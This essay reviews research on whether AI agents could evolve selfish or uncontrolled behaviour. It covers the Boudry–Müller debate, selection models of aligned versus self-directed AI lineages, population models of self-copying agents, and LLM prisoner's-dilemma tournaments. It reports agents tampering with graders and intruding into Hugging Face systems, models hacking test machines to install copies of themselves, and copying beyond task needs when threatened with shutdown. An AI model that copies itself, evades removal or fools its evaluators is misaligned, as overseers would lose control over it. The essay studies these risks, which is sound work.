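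Tierra is a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody scores the programs or chooses which ones reproduce. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), such systems have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. They provide the best experimental support for the claim that selfishness can evolve in software without anyone designing it. But the programs in Tierra live in a closed environment where only copying counts. They have no customers who could abandon them for behaving badly, so Tierra doesn't show what happens when copying depends on customers.

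Their breeder examples include genetic algorithms, which date from the 1960s. A programmer generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best, varies them and repeats the cycle. Developers now apply similar cycles to prompts and whole models. Müller and his co-authors think some recent methods are moving closer to an ecosystem, above all the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version can do something useful and interesting. The changes can also improve the system's ability to write further versions.

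Boudry points out that humans chose the tests. The agents had to fix software bugs in one benchmark and solve programming problems in another, and their scores largely determined which of them produced offspring. He therefore classifies the machine as an example of breeding. He is right by the definition in the abstract, because a system in which people set the selection criteria is a breeder scenario rather than an ecosystem, even if the variation is automated.

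A stronger objection to the comparison with domestic animals, from Müller and his co-authors, is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it evade control. Breeders selected cattle for milk and maize for plant size, and neither trait helps the organism escape its owner. In its press release on the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that an organism doesn't have to be clever to manipulate another, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

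Boudry responds with the example of chess computers, which developers have selected for strength for decades. They now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This shows that ability in one domain can grow without any drive to dominate. It is much weaker evidence about agents with tools, because a chess program can act only on the board, however well it plays. The rabies example also has a weakness. It shows that a simple replicator can manipulate its host, but the virus acquired this ability by spreading from host to host outside anyone's control, a condition that Boudry says today's AI does not meet.

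Müller and his co-authors also argue that imperfect control selects for agents that can escape it, much as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. The comparison works well for agents that can copy themselves after surviving an attempt to remove them. It needs an extra step when people do the copying, because an agent that gets past a test leaves no copies until somebody deploys it. The test then favours agents that pass it for any reason.

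### The exchange in PNAS

On 2 July 2026, PNAS published a comment by Boudry, *Domesticated, not feral*, and a reply by Müller and colleagues. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the original paper had exaggerated how close it was. The reply began with the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

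Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), objects that the principle ignores what people lose when a technology is delayed. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power that prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and for suspensions of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic. But he is open to a version restricted to catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. The two sides are therefore close on policy for fully feral agents.

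They disagree more about deception. Müller and colleagues wrote in the reply that deception already emerges from training and could give AIs leverage over people. Boudry distinguishes deception from its appearance. In biology, a deceptive signal helps the deceiver's genes to spread, but he argues that a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. In his view, its apparent deceit is mostly an imitation of human writing, and laboratories train against it when they notice it.

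However, whether propagation depends on deceiving people is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between a model and the agents built on it. If users keep an assistant because it hides its mistakes well, and then copy its prompt, successful deception increases its number of descendants, and Boudry's own definition would apply. The repeated retraining he points to may also leave the kinds of deception that are hardest to detect, because developers can train only against the deception they notice.

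One incident from 2026 shows that AI agents can act aggressively without an evolved drive to do so. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. Because they attacked real systems, imitation of stories about rogue AI is at best an incomplete explanation. But nobody has shown that the behaviour came from differential copying over generations, so the incident is not evidence for Hendrycks's evolutionary argument either.

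Another warning in the reply is that as AI systems grow more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their outward behaviour. Boudry concedes this but notes that breeders have always worked this way. The comparison is reassuring only if bad traits appear before an agent is copied. A breeder can watch a dog for years before breeding from it, whereas an operator can copy an agent thousands of times after an afternoon of tests.

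Boudry expects that some AIs will eventually go feral, through an accident or a malicious release. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. But in *The Selfish Machine?*, he and Friederich had classified most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they do not mutate. Some viruses do rewrite their own code, but malware has developed mainly through the work of human programmers, so its history is only weak evidence about replicators that improve by themselves.

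He also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A parasite that kills every host dies out too, so the comparison holds only for AIs that need people to survive.

Rana and Singh joined the exchange on 10 July. They welcomed the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but objected that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They proposed assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as whether the model is capable or deceptive. Their proposal treats the ability to evolve as a matter of degree, which suits the disputed cases better than a choice between two labels.

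### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao's draft of November 2026 presents a model of the kind Cowen asked for, and it includes people's choices. An AI instance, in effect one running copy of an AI model, can take either an aligned action, which provides a service to people and uses some of the instance's resources, or a self-directed action, which puts all its resources into making more copies. These labels describe only behaviour, not motives. Lineages differ in the share of their instances that take the aligned action.

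In normal generations, self-directed instances leave more copies than aligned ones. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared weights or infrastructure, hits every instance of a lineage at once, and people restore some of them. If people prefer to restore instances that helped them, aligned instances are more likely to be restored, which at least partly makes up for the fewer copies they leave in normal generations.

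In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a shock occurs in 5% of generations. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.8. After a shock, people restore all of the aligned instances and none of the self-directed ones. The table shows lineages that start at the same size and go through 19 normal generations and one shock. The final column is calculated from these values.

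| Share of aligned instances | Growth factor, normal generation | Growth factor, shock | Final size (fully aligned lineage = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

A self-directed instance leaves more copies on average than an aligned one, 1.9 per generation against 1.76. But growth multiplies across generations, so a lineage that leaves no copies in any one generation dies out, however much it grew before. The lineage that splits its instances evenly between the two types does best.

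Lo and Zhao derive a general formula for the aligned share that selection favours when people offer restoration but no other reward:

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/*r*

Here *p* is the probability of a shock, and *c* is the fraction of normal reproduction that an instance gives up by helping. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, and *r* is the difference, 2*s* − 1. *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> is the ratio of the lineage's capacity to restore itself to the capacity people provide. The formula applies when *s* is above one half. A result below zero means no aligned action, and a result above one means all instances are aligned.

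In the example, *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10, so the favoured share is 50% when people never make mistakes. If *s* falls to 0.9, the share drops to 38%. If the lineage can also restore itself at 30% of the human capacity, the share drops to 2.5%. If *s* falls below about 0.74, selection favours no aligned action, even in a lineage that depends entirely on people for restoration.

Dependence on people is therefore not enough. If aligned instances make people richer, and people then support all AI lineages equally, the helpful lineage makes a sacrifice that benefits its rivals as much as itself. People must direct their support to the lineages that helped. Rewards in normal times can achieve more than restoration alone. Selection favours full alignment if an aligned instance's expected extra reward makes up for what it sacrifices by helping. Cowen's users who recommend the AIs that please them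 could have this effect, provided that those AIs are the ones that help them.

These conditions may not last. A lineage can invest in restoring itself, and once this protects it better than an equal investment in helping people, the share that selection favours investing in people drops abruptly to zero. People may also stop evaluating AIs, because evaluation takes effort and, if everyone benefits from the resulting alignment, those who leave the work to others do better. Even when evaluators keep some of the benefit for themselves, evaluation survives only if enough people are already doing it.

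Even if some AI activity is aligned, there may be too little of it to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI can grow without human help and the aligned share stays below a required level, the human population declines to zero. In 52% of one set of 1,000 simulated histories that differed only in their shocks, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations. But if AIs cannot restore themselves at all, they cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers collapse as people become fewer. This is the condition under which Boudry's comparison with parasites holds.

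Lo and Zhao then let people punish AIs they judge to be self-directed by cutting the number of copies those AIs can make. Helping reduces an instance's copies by 10%, looking helpful without helping by 15%, and escaping supervision by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. With a 10% penalty, self-directed instances still leave the most copies. Genuine helpers do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. At 90%, instances that only look helpful do best, because they are never punished, while genuine helpers are sometimes punished by mistake. This can happen without any instance intending to deceive, so the result avoids Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity.

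The effects of a favourable period of control may also mostly fade. If helping reduces an AI's replication rate by 5%, people stop distinguishing between AIs, and shocks are rare, then the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations.

How long this takes in years depends on what counts as a generation. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Lo and Zhao count each cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which lasts three months to a year. In three of their cases, a population needed a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to its favoured mix. That is 12 to 45 human generations, at 50 AI generations per human generation. At one generation a minute, 2,200 generations would take about a day and a half. Agents that inherit prompts or notes can change faster than models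 that must be trained, so Hendrycks's rate may suit those agents and Lo and Zhao's may suit trained models.

As Lo and Zhao say, the thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities in them. The insurance effect also requires instances of one lineage to act independently. If all instances acted alike in each generation, a mixture would no longer spread the risk, and selection would favour a lineage that always took the same action. Copies of a single AI model share weights and training, so this assumption could easily fail. Lo and Zhao's model still shows that selection can favour either action, and that Hendrycks's conclusion does not follow from variation, heredity and competition alone.

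### Whether buyers' choices count as control

The remaining disagreement is about who controls copying in an ordinary market. Müller and his co-authors argue that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. When anyone can download and modify a model, thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors decide what spreads, and some select for virality, filter evasion or the ability to attack. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication was always decentralised, since thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a common plan and their differing tastes made breeds diverge. In his view, an AI bred to be addictive is a product of human greed, like a cigarette, rather than of blind evolution.

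Both descriptions fit the same facts, so choosing between them does not tell us what will spread. Lo and Zhao's targeting accuracy is more useful because it measures how far people's support depends on the behaviour they want. Buyers' choices control a trait only if buyers can observe it and care about it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, humans wrote the payment rule, yet accuracy collapsed because payment did not depend on it. The harm is clear without calling the agents selfish, so this market is at least consistent with the title of Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

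Buyers may also observe a harmful trait perfectly and still want it, because the harm falls on others. If one of the two research agents that agreed to swap findings sends filler while its partner cooperates, it earns its owner 5 points instead of 3. The owner decides whether to copy the agent and has good reason to do so. The agent may be completely obedient, never deceive its owner and accept being switched off, and still exploit every other agent it meets. The closest comparison is Boudry and Friederich's fighting dogs, which are bred to be vicious towards other animals or towards people other than their keepers. Aviation is a poor comparison, because a passenger who picks an unsafe airline risks dying in a crash, whereas a firm that picks an exploitative agent gains at its trading partners' expense.

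## When a population of self-copying agents grows or dies out

The replicator equation does not determine the size of a population. As long as people pay for the computers, they decide how many agents run. Agents that set up further agents on computers nobody gave them would not be bound by that limit. Their number, like that of wild animals, would depend on whether they gained members faster than they lost them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapted a basic model of animal populations to this case, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face. A few months earlier, *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) had derived indicators of AI risk from ecological models.

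### Additions and losses

Crawley and Tanaka call each member of the population a unit. A unit is an active AI system with a model, tools, memory and a resource budget. It joins the population only when it can help add more units. Copied weights that nobody runs do not count, and an agent that moves to another machine does not raise the total. A controlling agent and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. The population can also gain a unit by recruiting an agent that already runs elsewhere. It loses units when they use up their budgets or lose access to a computer, or when somebody finds them and shuts them down.

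In the simplest version of the model, every agent works alone and makes one attempt to add agents in each interval of length τ. The population *N* then changes at this rate:

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

Here *q* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost per interval.

Suppose that κ is 0.5, so half of all successes lead to a new active agent, and that μ is 10%. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 100 agents add 5 and lose 10, while 10,000 agents add 500 and lose 1,000. Both populations shrink by 5% per interval because size multiplies additions and losses equally. A population of any size would break even at *q* = μ/κ, which is 20% here, and can be expected to grow above that figure. Measuring how often a single agent succeeds and how quickly agents disappear would therefore be enough to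 find out whether such agents would spread.

### A critical population size

Now suppose that the agents divide the work among themselves, share what they discover and make one joint attempt per interval. The equation becomes:

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

The only new element is *p*(*N*), the probability that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds. Crawley and Tanaka derive it by treating an attempt as a search through a tree of possible steps. They assume that searching slightly deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that have failed so far. But each further level multiplies the number of paths, so the cost of searching rises exponentially with depth. If *N* agents do *N* times as much useful work as one, the depth they can reach rises only with the logarithm of *N*. Together, these assumptions give:

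*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)(*N*/*N*<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

*N*<sub>ref</sub> is the size of a tested group, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is that group's success rate. The exponent β is the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2<sup>−β</sup>, so agents gain more from working together when β is larger.

The population breaks even when *p*(*N*) equals *p*<sub>crit</sub> = μ/κ. Solving for *N* gives the critical size:

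*N*<sub>crit</sub> = *N*<sub>ref</sub> × [(1 − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>crit</sub>)]<sup>1/β</sup>

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success probability of 0.10, but they need 0.20 to break even. The fraction in the formula is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so the exponent is 1/0.035, or about 28.6. Raising 1.125 to that power gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463. The tested group would die out, but 1,000 agents with the same individual abilities would be expected to multiply.

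Halving the gain to 0.0175 doubles the exponent to about 57.1 and raises the critical size to about 13,400. The table compares the two cases, using the values of κ and μ above.

| Agents | Success probability, gain 0.035 | Expected change per 100 agents | Success probability, gain 0.0175 | Expected change per 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0 | 10.0% | −5.0 |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2 | 12.8% | −3.6 |
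| 463 | 20.0% | 0 | 15.1% | −2.4 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1 | 16.3% | −1.9 |
| 13,400 | 28.9% | +4.4 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 33.7% | +6.9 | 22.8% | +1.4 |

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect. Under a weak Allee effect, small populations still grow, but more slowly than larger ones. The effect is named after the ecologist Warder Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

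Crawley and Tanaka conclude that a safe result with a few agents does not show that many agents of the same kind are safe. They want developers to raise agent numbers gradually while measuring how success changes. They call growth above the critical size "takeoff", but in their example it would start slowly. With the values in the table, 1,000 agents would need about 47 intervals to double, or two days if an attempt took an hour. Growth then speeds up only slightly, and the population would need more than 300 million agents before a joint attempt succeeded half the time.

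### How free-riding would slow growth

Crawley and Tanaka do not model free-riding, but one can infer its effect from their formula. In the example, the population breaks even once it does as much useful searching as 463 hard-working agents. If half the agents left the search to the others, breaking even would take 926 agents.

Free-riding would matter far more if it became more common in larger groups, where each agent's contribution makes less difference to the outcome. Suppose all 16 agents in the test worked, but the number of working agents grew only with the square root of the population. The critical size would then be 13,400, the same as with half the gain, because only 463 of those agents would be working.

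Selection could make this worse for the population. In the model, a successful attempt lets every member set up new agents, even those that did not help. An idle agent could therefore save its budget for copying itself and leave more descendants than one that helped. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and defection could push a growing population back below its critical size. The model cannot show this because it keeps the mix of agents fixed, which leaves out the inherited differences that selection requires.

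Defection inside the population would help the people whose computers the agents occupied, because agents that cooperated more reliably with one another could do more harm to everyone else. If several populations competed for the same computers, those with fewer free-riders would also tend to outgrow the rest.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The threshold depends heavily on how many agents a success adds. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a successful joint attempt adds κ*N* agents, in proportion to the population's size. That could be right if the agents found a way in that each could then use separately. But suppose that a success gave them one computer with room for eight new agents, however many had taken part. A population of 463 would then add 1.6 agents per interval on average and lose 46. Collaboration would still raise the chance of success, but larger populations would shrink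 faster, and there would be no takeoff.

In the model, computers, credentials and agents to recruit also never become scarce, so a population above the threshold grows forever. Crawley and Tanaka say that where scarcity matters, κ should fall as the population grows. In the example, a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 would be enough to stop a population of 1,000 agents from growing.

The loss rate also stays constant, although a large population might be easier to detect. If losses rose from 10% to 12.5% per interval, the break-even probability would be 25% and the critical size about 2,900. The critical size is hard to estimate because it is so sensitive to small changes, but this sensitivity would help defenders, who could raise it a great deal by removing slightly more agents.

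Crawley and Tanaka examine other ways in which useful work might depend on numbers:

- If agents partly duplicate each other's searches, so that useful work grows as *N*<sup>0.72</sup>, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,714.
- If work levels off because every result has to pass through the same channel or evaluator, the critical size is about 550 in their example. But no population can grow at all unless the gain exceeds about 0.026.
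- If extra agents get in each other's way, so that useful work peaks at 1,500 agents and then falls, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Such a population would settle near the upper figure.

The formula also implies that enough searching will eventually solve any problem. If instead 85% of attempts failed however long the agents searched, the chance of success could never exceed 15%, and a population that needed a 20% chance to sustain itself would shrink at every size.

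The equation describes averages, but agents that make a joint attempt succeed or fail together. With the values used here, a population of 463 grows by 40% in one interval out of five and shrinks by 10% in the other four, so the average change is zero. But these changes compound, as in Lo and Zhao's model of shocks, and one success and four failures leave only 92% of the population. To hold its size in the long run, the population would need a success probability of about 24%, which requires roughly 1,900 agents. Chance could also push a small population above the threshold or wipe out a large one.

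There is little evidence on the size of the collaboration gain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol, working as 1, 4 or 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort. On a software security test, the fitted gains ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. In the worked example, the critical size would be about 1,780 at the lowest of these gains and 88 at the highest. On a test of difficult web searches, the gains were higher, from 0.113 to 0.328. Each fit used only three data points, and neither test measured whether agents could add members to a population. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They point out, however, that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results for groups of agents on security-related tasks cover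 at most 16 agents.

### The ability to copy

An agent that cannot make a working copy of itself can add to its population only by recruiting others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the separate skills that self-replication would require, such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These two were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. In a real attempt, a model would also have to combine these steps and avoid detection. If four steps each succeeded 60% of the time, independently, all four would succeed in about 13% of attempts. The institute thought the models it had tested, released up to October 2025, were unlikely to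 replicate themselves under real conditions.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The target computers were deliberately easy to break into, each with a single known type of weakness and no further defences. The published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused, but the last column of the table, calculated from the same counts, includes them.

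| Model | What it copied | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Another model | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Another model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Another model | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Another model | 0% | 0% |

Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, particularly for models with public weights, since users can modify these to refuse less often. The highest figure, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, measures how often it installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B when it did not refuse. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers, and the agents had no access to their weights, so they could not copy themselves. Any further copying would have depended on Qwen's weaker abilities.

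A copy also counted as a success if it merely answered requests, whereas Crawley and Tanaka would count it as a unit only if it could help add more units. When Air and colleagues had copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attack new targets, 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third produced another working copy. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B took 2 hours and 41 minutes to make a chain of three copies on rented machines in different countries, without human help after the first instruction. This single run shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't establish a success rate.

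In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares many such test environments to "soft jelly" and suggests the results might look much less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring. However, the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, so results from any one generation of models soon go out of date.

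### The tendency to copy

Air and colleagues instructed their agents to replicate, so they measured ability rather than how often agents would replicate unprompted. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models without telling them to replicate. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of computers and had tools for starting more copies of that service. In one task, agents had to handle a surge of requests. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials, so a test of ability alone would have rated them equally. But Qwen made more copies than the task required every time, and Claude never did.

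In a second task, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. The results were reversed, with Claude Sonnet 4 making too many copies in 90% of trials and Qwen-2.5-72B in none. A model's tendency to copy itself depends on the situation, so one test cannot establish it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same Shanghai laboratory, also tested copying under the threat of termination and found a gap between being able to copy and responding correctly.

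Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding agents to consume the cluster's resources during the surge of requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial, although the paper's text describes the Claude models as fully compliant. When agents were also told they would be shut down if they failed, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. The paper presents this as a concerning sign of self-preservation, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance.

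Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, while the UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The two findings are compatible because, in the Shanghai tests, starting more copies was an ordinary way to do the assigned job, and "uncontrolled" meant making more copies than the job required. This could waste a lot of computing power, but it is different from an agent deciding on its own to spread to other people's machines.

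### From copies to sustained growth

A population of agents can shrink even if its members are able and inclined to copy themselves. None of these tests measured how long copies would survive if people were trying to remove them, so they provide no estimate of μ. The 6% success rate at the third step does give a rough threshold for growth if copies work independently. If each success adds one agent, the population shrinks whenever more than 6% of its members disappear in the time one attempt takes. Copies attacking together could succeed more often, but Air and colleagues did not test this.

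## Which strategies win in repeated games under selection

When cooperators and defectors meet at random and only once, defectors leave more copies, whatever the mix of the two. Agents that meet the same partner repeatedly can base their next move on the partner's last one. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

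### When repetition protects cooperation

Suppose the two research agents who swap findings, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, meet again after each round with probability *w*.

Two tit-for-tat agents earn 3 points each in every round. An agent that always defects earns 5 from tit-for-tat in the first round but only 1 in every later round, because tit-for-tat then defects too. The defector therefore gains 2 points at the start and loses 2 in each later round. The average number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), so constant defection brings no advantage when:

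2*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2, which means *w* ≥ 1/2

If the chance of another round, *w*, is at least one half, a constant defector cannot score more than the members of a tit-for-tat population. The table shows the total points per match for several stopping probabilities (1 − *w*).

| Chance that the match stops after each round | Tit-for-tat against itself | Constant defector against tit-for-tat | Share of tit-for-tat needed to spread among defectors |
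|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | Cannot spread |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | Cannot spread |

Tit-for-tat has trouble spreading when it is rare. Against a constant defector, it earns one point less than another defector would, because it cooperates in the first round. A lone tit-for-tat agent among defectors therefore leaves fewer copies than they do, and the strategy can spread only if agents using it meet each other often enough. When further rounds are likely enough, a population of either type can resist a few newcomers of the other, so the starting mix decides which one takes over.

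The threshold of one half applies only to constant defection. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on against tit-for-tat. In a short match, it often collects the first 5 points and the match ends before tit-for-tat retaliates. Tit-for-tat resists this strategy only when *w* is at least two-thirds.

### Seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with these payoffs. The chance that a match would end after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. They told the language models this chance and asked them to maximise their total score. By the calculation above, tit-for-tat can hold out against both kinds of defector at 10% and 25%, but against neither at 75%.

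Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model. Each of these tournaments had five phases. In each phase, every agent played every other, and strategies with higher scores per move received more copies in the next phase. The seventh tournament had four copies each of the OpenAI and Gemini models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a "Bayesian" program that guesses its opponent's strategy and plays the best response. The language models made almost 32,000 decisions and wrote a reason for each.

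| Tournament | Gemini: cooperation rate | Gemini: copies at start and end | OpenAI: cooperation rate | OpenAI: copies at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63% | 2, 2 | 81% | 2, 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 47% | 2, 2 | 80% | 2, 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 2, 2 | 88% | 2, 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 2, 2 | 87% | 2, 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 2% | 2, 16 | 96% | 2, 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, random player added each phase | 84% | 2, 3 | 87% | 2, 2 |
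| Three companies' models, 10% | 93% | 4, 6 | 96% | 4, 3 |

The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the differences in the number of copies are small, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so an extra copy or two may be due to chance. The difference was large in the tournament with a 75% chance of stopping. Gemini switched to almost constant defection, which is the best strategy in theory, while GPT-4o mini never defected first and had died out by the third phase.

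Gemini's success was bad for the population. At the end it shared the tournament with eight copies of "suspicious tit-for-tat", which opens with a defection and then copies its partner's previous move. This strategy never cooperates with a partner that never does. In almost every match in the final population, each agent must therefore have earned 1 point per move, a third of what cooperators earn from each other.

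In longer matches, with the newer models and a 10% chance of stopping, the Bayesian program grew from two copies to seven by exploiting weak opponents and cooperating with those that would retaliate. Tit-for-tat kept its two copies. The threshold compares tit-for-tat with only one kind of defector. In a more varied population, strategies can also gain by telling their opponents apart.

The models also reacted differently to being exploited. In the tournament with three companies' models, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time after a partner defected against it, compared with 47% for the OpenAI model and 9% for Gemini. Claude, the most forgiving model, ended with five copies, behind Gemini with six and ahead of the OpenAI model with three.

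At a 25% chance of stopping, the population with the newer models did not change, and Payne and Alloui-Cros call this level a "sweet spot" for stability. But the result may come from rounding. They rounded each strategy's number of copies to a whole number, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third and about 13% below it to lose one. Smaller advantages had no effect, even if they were consistent.

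In their written reasons, Gemini models mentioned the length of the game more often than OpenAI models did. In one of the rare cases in which Gemini cooperated when each round had a 75% chance of being the last, it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the reasoning shaped the decision. The mistake is consistent with the choice to cooperate, but a single case cannot rule out that the model would have cooperated anyway.

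### Newer models and different starting mixes

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write complete strategies before play instead of choosing one move at a time. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt. ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into code. Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) extended the experiment to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

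Each simulated population had twelve agents, all using strategies from the same model. Each agent had a fixed attitude and drew one of the 25 strategies for that attitude at random before each match. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so retaliation was a serious threat. An agent that always defected would earn 1,004 points against tit-for-tat, while two cooperators would earn 3,000 each.

After every agent had played every other, the simulation copied one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, and replaced a randomly picked agent with the copy. This procedure, called a Moran process, continued until all twelve agents had the same attitude. If attitude had no effect on scores, each attitude would take over in a share of runs equal to its starting share of agents. Aggressive agents would then take over in 33% of runs that start with four agents of each attitude, and in 67%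 of runs that start with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. These figures serve the same purpose as the neutral condition in the simulated market.

Zúñiga Bolívar ran every case 500 times, then repeated it with "noise", a 10% chance that each move would flip to its opposite. He used three styles of prompt: a direct request, a request followed by self-criticism and rewriting, and a version that disguised the game as, for example, a trade negotiation. The table gives the lowest and highest share of runs that aggressive agents won across the three prompts.

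| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| *Expected by chance* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |

Without noise, aggressive agents always won less often than chance would predict, even when they started as the majority. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two. Neutral strategies mostly behaved like cooperative ones, so it matters little which of the two won.

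Noise helped aggressive agents from an equal start in every combination. It may do so by shrinking the advantage of cooperating, as a calculation with tit-for-tat illustrates. If each move has a 10% chance of flipping, one accidental defection starts a chain of retaliation, and two tit-for-tat agents average 2.25 points per round in the long run instead of 3. A constant defector's average against tit-for-tat rises from 1 to 1.6, because some of its moves flip to cooperation and tit-for-tat responds by cooperating. The advantage of cooperating therefore falls from 2 points to 0.65. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also helps aggressive agents by making deliberate exploitation harder to distinguish from accidents.

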